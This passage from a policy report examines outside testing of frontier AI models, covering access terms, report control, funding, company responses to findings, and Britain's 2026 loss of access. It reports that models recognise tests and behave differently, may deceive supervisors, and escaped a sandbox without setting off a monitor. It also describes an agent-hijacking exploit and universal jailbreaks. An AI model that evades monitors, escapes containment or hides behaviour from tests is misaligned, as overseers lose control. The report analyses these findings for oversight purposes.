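The terms vary a lot. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared them for eight companies' leading models, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other five reported the following:

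| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions of the model | Not stated | Evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without training to refuse | Two to three weeks | OpenAI must approve reports on pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An early version with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind's staff write the report |
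| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without training to refuse | More than five weeks | Evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without training to refuse | Not stated | Evaluators publish freely after release |

The stated terms that xAI and Z.ai offer outside evaluators are among the best, though both companies scored badly in the Future of Life Institute's overall grades. Like Google DeepMind, xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them whether their access was as good as xAI's terms suggest.

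When an ordinary model refuses to explain a step in making a toxin, the evaluator can't tell whether the model can't answer or has been trained not to. A "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse, answers if it can. The AI Security Institute wants access to both this version and the one the company plans to release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further. The comparison lists no company that let evaluators fine-tune its model.

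The Forum, by contrast, wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to prove that they can protect it before they get it. That isn't unreasonable, because a helpful-only model is dangerous in the wrong hands and every outsider with deep access is another target for thieves. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to match kinds of access with their risks and ways to reduce them. But it is hard to know what information is necessary to find a problem that nobody has found yet, and the company usually decides.

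Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give qualified outside evaluators adequate time, computing power, information and access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards and, for example, its internal activity. They also promise not to store or analyse what evaluators type into the model without permission. A company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, and that model's score would then mean little. The code makes exceptions when a company has shown that its model is as safe as an existing one, or can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search.

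Evaluators also have too little time. Two to three weeks is too short for all three tiers of the British institute's testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and the American government centre as evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests. It raises a particular concern that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which may make short tests less reliable than they used to be.

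Outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely, too late to prevent any harm from that first internal use.

Researchers without an agreement with the company are worse off. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer fully protected outsiders who test its models in good faith, and that company policies often discouraged such testing. A researcher who breaks a safeguard to show that it is weak looks much like a customer breaking the rules. Stanford HAI proposes a legal safe harbour for this research.

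### Who controls the report

OpenAI let evaluators publish without approval if they tested the public version of GPT-5. Evaluators who tested it before release were under a confidentiality agreement, so they needed OpenAI's consent to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card. METR did publish its full report on GPT-5. At Google DeepMind, outside evaluators chose their own methods, but the company's experts then rated how serious the results were and wrote them up.

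Companies have a good reason to review evaluators' reports before publication, because a detailed account of how to defeat a biological safeguard would help anyone trying to do so. But a company can also use that review to remove findings that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell why something was removed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines reviews that draw on a company's non-public information, warns about exit clauses. These let a developer stop publication if it dislikes the findings. If an evaluator discovered that a company's monitoring missed half of its agents' dangerous actions, the company could use the clause, and the public would learn only that a review took place, which some readers would probably find reassuring. In their defence, exit clauses may persuade a nervous company to take part at all, and it could still act privately on what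 it learned.

Companies sometimes give up some of this control. For METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. However, METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

When companies do report outside tests, they often do it badly. Brundage and colleagues found that many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about their methods. The paper also cites analyses suggesting that reporting quality has fallen. If a system card says only that "external experts tested the model for cyber risks", readers can't tell whether the experts spent three weeks with a helpful-only model or an afternoon with the public one.

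*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the context of an evaluation along with its result, since an audit can only improve decisions if the tests are sound and somebody uses the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that every evaluation produce a public statement with required sections on what it covered, the overall result and its limitations. The company and an oversight body would both receive the full, confidential report. Including the oversight body matters more than the format, because at present the company may be the only other organisation that knows what the evaluator found, and the evaluator may have promised not to disclose it.

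Better forms won't help much if there is nothing definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies seldom make structured, falsifiable claims about risk. An auditor can test a claim that filters block 99 per cent of a known set of attacks, but not a statement that the company takes misuse seriously.

### Who pays

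Outside evaluators run fewer of the evaluations than their prominence suggests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and, where possible, to that organisation's funders. Companies ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others ran about 166, or slightly more than two per system card. The same few evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

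Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside evaluators for their time, which creates the same risk of leniency as a company paying its own auditor. METR refuses such payment, but this removes only part of the pressure to be lenient, because METR still needs companies to give it access to their next models.

An evaluator that turns down companies' money has few other sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplies the money, and that funding is much more concentrated than chance would produce. Relying on these funders creates a different vulnerability, because a donor who fears AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results, just as a developer might prefer comforting ones. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators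 for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

None of this shows that money has changed a finding. A useful test would compare paid and unpaid evaluators examining the same model version, but system cards average about two outside evaluations each, so there is little to compare. The Forum admits that the field has no settled way to pay for assessments and can't grow properly without one. Public funding is an obvious alternative. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, and the Future of Life Institute complained in July 2026 that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

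### The Belfer Center's count

The best evidence on whether companies act on outside findings comes from the Belfer Center study published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into 1,120 findings and looked for public responses from companies and policymakers.

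A finding counted as adverse if it met all of these conditions:

- It was empirical, so a general warning or an argument was not enough.
- It concerned a model or developer that the researchers could identify.
- It pointed to something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

The last condition is fair to the companies because it is based on dangers they have described themselves. But it may leave out problems such as the unauthorised behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026, which the company's capability thresholds didn't cover.

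The researchers then applied a stricter test for significant risk. For findings that passed it, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the problem, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. Neither a vague promise to "keep improving safety" nor a real repair announced without mentioning the evaluator would count.

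| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | |
| Of these, with a documented company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Of these, without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

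The 86 per cent applies only to the 179 findings that most clearly called for a response, so it does not mean that companies ignored 86 per cent of what evaluators told them. Most of the 1,120 findings did not count as adverse. Some might show that a model was not dangerous, which would leave the company nothing to repair.

Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, a slightly better record than companies had, though policymakers were judged by a looser measure. Only one of the 40 cases involved binding action. In the other 39, as far as the record shows, the developer could have carried on as before.

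The count could make companies look worse than they are. Companies had less than four months to answer findings from August 2026. A developer that had already replaced a model might see no point in repairing it, and one that had published a model's weights couldn't change downloaded copies. People could also disagree about whether a response is "proportionate". These objections might justify reclassifying a fair number of cases, but a great many would have to change to turn 14 per cent into a good record.

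### A flaw that OpenAI fixed in a day

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case involving ChatGPT Agent that appears to have everything the Belfer Center researchers looked for. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf and can use websites where the user has logged in.

In July 2025, testers at the US government centre then called CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought other protections would stop an attacker from using either one. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions it mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

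The testers reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the weakness within one business day. OpenAI named the centre and described the weakness and the fix. It is fairly clear that the testers made a difference. OpenAI had tested the product itself, but it might not have found the attack soon without help, because the attack required an unusual mix of traditional hacking and knowledge of AI.

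But CAISI had only studied the product's design before release. It attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so for a while the public was using a product with a serious flaw. The case shows that a government tester can get a flaw in a product repaired quickly after its release.

The AI Security Institute reports a much larger set of findings, 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, from an exercise with the testing company Gray Swan. Its brief announcement doesn't name a company that repaired any of them. Some developers may well have used the results, but the public can't tell from the announcement how many of the vulnerabilities have been fixed, if any.

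### Repairs the public can't see

The Belfer Center researchers limited their conclusion to public, attributable evidence. Security staff often prefer to fix a vulnerability quietly, because announcing it could help attackers who know of a similar one elsewhere.

If companies had privately dealt with 65 of the 154 unanswered findings, they would have responded to 90 of the 179, just over half. To reach a response rate of 90 per cent, they would need to have privately dealt with 137 of the 154. A moderate amount of private work would therefore make their record much better than it looks, but the record would be good only if they had dealt with almost all of the unanswered findings.

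The count may also miss many successful repairs because it starts from published reports. If a tester privately tells a company about a flaw and the company fixes it, the finding may never be published, while academics who study a model from outside normally publish whatever they find. The 179 findings therefore probably include too few from close partnerships, where companies are most likely to listen. Secrecy can also hide failures, since an exit clause could keep a serious finding from being published even though the company did nothing about it.

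British officials say that a lot of this work happens in private. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the institute was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used. The claim that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release is harder to trace. Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute it to the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT. In that report's review of the institute's year, DSIT (2026) credited it with testing more than 30 models, securing access agreements with the major developers and publishing a report on AI trends, but not with getting any vulnerabilities fixed.

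According to the institute's own, slightly more precise summary, biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. However, the summary counts only discoveries, and the claim also requires evidence that the companies acted on them.

From May 2025 the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those planned for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users, and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about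 once a week.

The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to extra training for its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. It also closed gaps through which harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. It doesn't say how many repairs of each kind it made, or whether every report led to one.

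This is good evidence of influence, because the work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the repeated attacks let OpenAI test whether its repairs worked. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods, and anyone developing one would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

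The governments agree with the companies' account, which gives it some support, but their statements add little separate confirmation because the details of what changed come mostly from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the deep access the institute received and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. NIST says that OpenAI and Anthropic have described "concrete security improvements" that resulted from the American centre's work, and also refers readers to those posts.

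The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. This doesn't show how much outsiders contributed, because companies also test their own safeguards. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards alone. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a repaired safeguard is harder to break but can still be broken.

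It is plausible that companies test their models more thoroughly because they expect skilled outsiders to examine them, but nobody has measured this. The effect would not show up in any count. The outsiders would find less and seem less useful, even though they had made the model safer.

### What oversight looks like in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers also compared the organisations that evaluate AI with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They drew on these industries for the formal mechanisms they recommend.

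American drug manufacturing shows how such mechanisms work together. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can enter a factory, and they give the company a written list of any problems they find. The company normally has 15 business days to explain what it will do about them. If the answer is poor, the agency can send a public warning letter, inspect again or go to court. The company can dispute the findings, but it can't stay silent and wait for people to forget them.

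An AI evaluator has no equivalent to most of this. It gets access only if the company invites it. No rule obliges the company to reply by a certain date, and if the company says it has fixed the problem, the evaluator may not get access again to check. Even successful cases depend on the company's goodwill at each of these points. OpenAI chose to give the British testers repeated access, to act on what they found, and later to tell the public.

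The comparison is limited, partly because drug factory inspectors know fairly well what contamination looks like, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure some of the risks they care about most. If a law had forced companies to respond to every alarming result in 2023, they would have spent some of their effort responding to flaws in the tests. The comparison also covers only how oversight works in these industries, so we can't use it to estimate how much safer the same rules would make AI. But a duty to reply in writing would suit an immature science quite well, because a company could reply that it thinks a test is wrong and explain why, which might even improve the tests.

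### What evaluators have managed to change

The clearest changes evaluators have brought about are to companies' safeguards. The best-documented repairs were to specific flaws that testers could demonstrate with little room for dispute and engineers could fix without giving up much. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's computer is also bad for business, so the company and the evaluator both wanted it fixed.

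Outside evaluations have also changed what the public gets to read. METR needed nonpublic information to write its *Frontier Risk Report*, and it persuaded four competing companies to give up the right to approve the text. Companies can refuse these terms next time.

There is less evidence that evaluators can delay a model's release. OpenAI's most important pauses and delays in 2026 followed its own tests and accidents. It fixed the hijacking flaw when ChatGPT Agent was already on the market. An outside warning may have contributed to some company's private decision to wait, but there is no well-documented case of a developer holding back a model because an outsider objected when its own staff did not.

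There is also no proof that evaluators have made a company cancel a model, tighten the thresholds in its safety framework or give up a profitable way of training. These decisions cost far more than a patch, and the evidence behind them is usually less clear. If Apollo Research finds that a model sometimes deceives its supervisors, for example, the developer can't fix this by correcting a line of code. It might have to retrain the model for months without knowing whether this had removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it from the test. A company that wants to release on schedule can reasonably say that the evidence is uncertain, and the evaluator, who may have had three weeks with the model, will often have to agree.

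## Can public institutes steer without legal power?

A government AI safety institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, just as METR and Apollo Research do. But it also has public money, classified knowledge of threats, and ministers who can call other governments. The British AI Security Institute has developed these advantages the most, so it is a good test of how far a public body can steer without giving orders. In September 2026 it lost access to one of the world's strongest models, apparently because another government wanted to see new models first.

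### Testing, software, grants and staff

Early access is the most valuable tool that Britain's AI Security Institute has. Its testers used early access in 2025 to help OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, which shows wide cooperation, but it is unclear from that count how many were unreleased at the time or how long the testers had with each.

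Open-source software is a less visible way to steer. The institute released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that prompts the model and gives it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Because everyone can use the same parts, a developer can rerun an evaluator's test and check whether the results match.

Apollo Research adopted Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software, in 2024, and METR began moving to it from its own software, Vivaria. METR's move is good evidence of the institute's influence, since METR already had a working alternative and nobody could make it switch. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its own evaluations, along with a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask.

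Shared software affects how people test models, but it has little effect on what a company does with a bad result. Two organisations can run the same test in Inspect, agree that a model is dangerous, and still disagree about whether to release it.

Grants let the institute influence which problems researchers work on. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers, so companies helped pay for one of the institute's ways of influencing research. A grant clearly changes what its recipient studies, but it is much harder to link that work to a safeguard in a product.

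The institute can also exchange staff with companies through secondments. A developer might lend the institute an engineer for six months, or the institute might lend a tester to a developer. The institute also gains industry knowledge through permanent hires such as Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist there who had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like him know what to ask a developer for and can tell when an answer is evasive. Secondments and hires therefore inform the institute, but there is little public evidence that secondments have changed how a company trains or releases its models.

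### Published findings and meetings

An institute can also publish its findings and hope that developers, customers and legislators respond. For example, the AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another and raise an alarm if it misbehaves. The institute tested whether models could get past such a monitor.

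凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one in six of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

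A Chinese news site covered this within a day, so the institute's findings do reach a wide audience. It is unclear whether they change anything, since most published findings about serious risks have no documented response from the company. The institute also weakened its own leverage by giving the newest model in the experiment a codename, DERWENT, and not disclosing who made it. DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts, but customers and journalists cannot ask its developer why. The institute may have had to keep the developer anonymous to get access to the model.

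Convening has a similar problem. British officials brought governments and companies together at Bletchley Park in 2023, and in October 2026 the institute offered to help industry develop voluntary best practice. Butcher reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards. Such meetings can produce promises, as the Seoul meeting did, but a new standard would count as taken up only when a developer changed a practice to meet it.

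| Tool | Clearest sign of uptake | What happens if a developer stops cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early access | OpenAI repaired safeguards during testing | The institute loses it immediately |
| Inspect | METR and Apollo Research adopted it | Evaluators can keep using it |
| Grants | Researchers took the money, and companies added to it | Existing projects continue, perhaps with less support |
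| Secondments and hires | Former company researchers joined the institute | Staff keep their knowledge, but it goes out of date |
| Published findings | Some companies credit particular repairs to them | The institute can still test public models |
| Convening | Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments | The meeting loses much of its point |

Inspect and the grants would continue even if an institute had a dispute with a developer, but they mostly influence researchers. Institutes need a company's permission to use the tool with the best record of changing its products.

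### The international network

Governments have tried to strengthen the institutes by linking them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

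The main practical work was joint testing, because institutes that run the same test differently can get very different results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20 per cent success rate, while one that allows ten and counts the task as completed if any attempt succeeds will record about 89 per cent. A government comparing the two figures might think they came from different models.

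In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They looked at its general knowledge, its answers in several languages, and whether it invented things not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method affected the results. The next exercise covered models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, covered AI agents.

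These exercises probably improved how the institutes test, but they could hardly have affected the release of the Llama, Mistral and Google models because all of them were already public. Llama 3.1 405B had been available to download since July 2024. There is also no well-documented case of a developer changing a later release because of a method the network agreed on. The network has therefore been a tool for stopping dangerous models in name only, although it was designed mainly to compare methods and did so.

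American and British testers came closer to real decisions when they worked together. After the AI Security Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, the two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before each model's release. Shared access to an unreleased model lets two institutes do things that a larger group can't do with a public one.

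In December 2025 the network took a more modest name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Like the British and American institutes, it dropped the word "safety". The new name arguably describes what the network had been doing all along. It could not do much more because, as CFG had noted in 2024, only the European member had regulatory powers. An agreement among the other members would not have bound any developer.

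Britain has kept making agreements with individual countries. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work on best practice in evaluation, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. Neither country can give Britain access to American models, which is what it most needs.

### How Britain lost access to a model

In the summer before the dispute of September 2026, the US government took a growing interest in who could use the strongest models. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect banning foreign users, because the Commerce Department worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to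 limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

CNBC later reported that the government was also approving the lists of organisations that could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

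On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that similar American organisations did get access. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute could not test before release.

The institute couldn't simply sign up as a customer afterwards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has weaker ones and is only for approved organisations. A tester can use Fable to find out how well the safeguards work, but needs something like Mythos to find out what the model could do without them.

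Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the British institute tested Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, which came out on 3 September. So British testers were still getting some of the most sensitive American models the week Anthropic withheld its own.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been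 "our policy with every new frontier model".

If Axios was right that the government made its first such request in June, this policy was only about three months old. The policy could still be consistent with the British test of Astra, because OpenAI may have let the US government test that model first.

### What each side confirmed

Much of this story relies on unnamed officials. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes responses from most of the parties. A few more come from Jones and from *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

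| Party | What it confirmed | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and it was working with the US government to widen access | Whether the White House had asked it to leave out the British institute |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Whether it received the request and complied |
| White House | An unnamed official gave the reason for the policy, but there was no formal reply to reporters | The wording of the request, and when the companies received it |
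| British government | An unnamed official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model | Which other models it missed |

The evidence is therefore strong that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, and fairly strong that Washington made the request. The evidence linking the two is weaker. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic's statement about coordinating with the government fits this. But Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and nobody has published when the request was made.

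The British institute's own record may also have had an influence. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. A developer or an American official might reasonably have hesitated to hand over a stronger model during the pause, although nobody has given this as the reason.

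It is also unclear whether the institute missed the three models launched on 22 September. Three days later, Kelly treated them as withheld from the institute, but neither company answered his questions.

### Whether access came back

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the British institute their models before release. According to Butcher, the newspaper said the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. The report had not been publicly confirmed. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

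The monitoring study in December provided better evidence. The institute had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and Anthropic released that model on 9 November. Anthropic must therefore have given British testers deep access by early November. This is close to proof that the two resumed cooperation, though neither seems to have announced it.

The other companies' position is less certain. The same study included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the institute had tested that model before the reported reversal, so its inclusion doesn't show that anything had resumed. DERWENT might have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or someone else.

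Britain's loss of access was short. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 launched about ten weeks apart, and the institute was testing again before the second launch. An institute that studies each new generation of models can tolerate missing one, but it would be much worse if that model turned out to have a dangerous new ability.

### Two governments and the same companies

Britain and Washington both wanted developers to submit to outside testing, but they disagreed about who should go first.

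Who tests first matters because testing takes time, and the second institute may not have enough left to test properly. Suppose a company has a model ready five weeks before its planned release. If American testers have it to themselves for the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, the British have five days left, which is enough for some automated tests but not for the expert work that a worrying result would require.

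Washington's concern was still reasonable. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software can help attackers as well as defenders, and an American official would naturally want to repair American systems before more people learned of the flaws. Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, has warned that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. British testing adds less to that danger than it might seem, because the model normally stays on the company's servers, though the test results are sensitive.

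The simplest remedy would be for both governments to test at the same time and share what they find, as they did in 2024. The technical staff seem willing. In October 2026, the day after the reported reversal, the AI Security Institute still described the American centre as a partner. But the request came from the White House rather than the centre, whose officials now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Good relations between two technical bodies don't help much when the politicians above one of them decide otherwise.

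Both governments relied on requests, but the American one carried more weight. Anthropic had seen Washington cut off its foreign users in June and could expect serious trouble if it refused. Turning down the British institute meant losing some credibility and a skilled tester. This difference may not explain Anthropic's decision, since it may also have agreed with the security argument. But the outcome is consistent with one of two competing metagovernors having authority over the company while the other depends on its goodwill.

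Bloomberg called the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it had to wait despite its money and skill. Of the four resources on Christopher Hood's list, it had treasure, organisation and plenty of contacts, but lacked authority where it needed it.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations to test. But the public lost a second opinion from the institute more likely to publish one than the American centre, which no longer reports on particular systems.

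A company could also use the rivalry as an excuse. A developer that expected an embarrassing British report could say that Washington had asked it to wait, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a secret, undated request was the real reason. There is no evidence that either company did this.

### Did restraint buy the access?

Defenders of the British approach say the institute got closer to frontier models than any regulator because it didn't try to regulate. No British law required companies to give it access, but OpenAI gave it deep access in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026, within weeks of a diplomatic row, Anthropic gave it a model with the safeguards switched off.

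They can also point out that a legal right of access might not have helped in September. If British law had ordered Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 while Washington told it not to, Anthropic would have had to offend one of the two governments. It could have kept the model out of Britain and lost very little, since only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Legal power is much weaker against a company that is following the wishes of its own, more powerful government than against one that is simply reluctant.

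The claim that no regulator had such access is less impressive than it sounds, because for most of the institute's life no regulator anywhere could demand the access that companies gave the institute voluntarily. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only began in August 2026.

Restraint was only one of the institute's attractions for companies. It also started early, hired well, had a large budget and belonged to a close American ally. The American centre also has no power to compel testing, and its budget is much smaller, yet by May it had agreements with five leading developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This suggests that companies are willing to work with a tester that can't punish them, but it doesn't show that they would refuse one that could.

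Critics reply that influence means little if somebody else can take it away. They are right that the institute could not get Mythos 5.1 on its own. According to the *Telegraph*, a minister had to lobby Washington, and a future minister may have less to offer or a worse relationship with the president. Staff who believe that a harsh report could lose them access to the next model may also soften the wording or leave out the worst result, and nobody outside the institute would know.

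The December study is some evidence against this fear. Less than two months after access reportedly returned, the institute published an unflattering result about Mythos 5.2 and named the model, though it was less frank about DERWENT.

On balance, the critics are right about how fragile the access is, but the events of September support a British access law less than they might hope, because as far as anyone can tell, Washington's request caused the trouble. The case for a law is stronger when a company is free to share a model but refuses because it fears what the testers will find. No such case has come up in public yet.

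### Evidence that would settle the argument

It would help if the institute published, for every major model, how many days it had before release, which versions it received and whether it could switch off the safeguards. The defenders would have support if a developer kept giving the same access after a damaging report, and the critics would if the testing period shrank after embarrassing results, for example from four weeks to one. The institute may be reluctant to publish this record, since developers could see it as pressure.

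British testers missed Mythos 5.1 but examined the Anthropic model that followed, which creates an accidental experiment. The institute could run its usual tests on the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the public version, and count the serious flaws it would have reported before release. If it found many more than in models it had tested in time, that would suggest early access makes products safer. If it found hardly any, Anthropic's own staff and its American testers had probably caught them already. One model would not prove much either way, but the comparison would take little effort.

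The most useful comparison will be with the European AI Office, which now has legal powers over the same companies that the British institute has to persuade. If developers give European testers versions as capable as British testers get, for as long, and let their engineers answer questions, then restraint was never the reason for Britain's access. If they give the Europeans only the version customers use and respond through lawyers, the defenders of restraint will have a much better case than they have today.

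## Do government pressure and law make voluntary promises hold?

In September 2026, Anthropic apparently withheld a new model from British testers because the White House asked it to. Later that month, the White House asked American developers to promise to control and audit their own models. Some of those developers are also legally required to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, so it is possible to compare how companies respond to government requests and to laws that carry penalties.

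### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. The accord has four layers, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

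1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

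Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The layers could have helped in September, when OpenAI's staff took hours to stop an agent that the company's monitoring had detected. An internal team could have found that delay earlier by running a drill, an auditor could have judged whether the drill was realistic, and the board committee could have insisted on a faster procedure.

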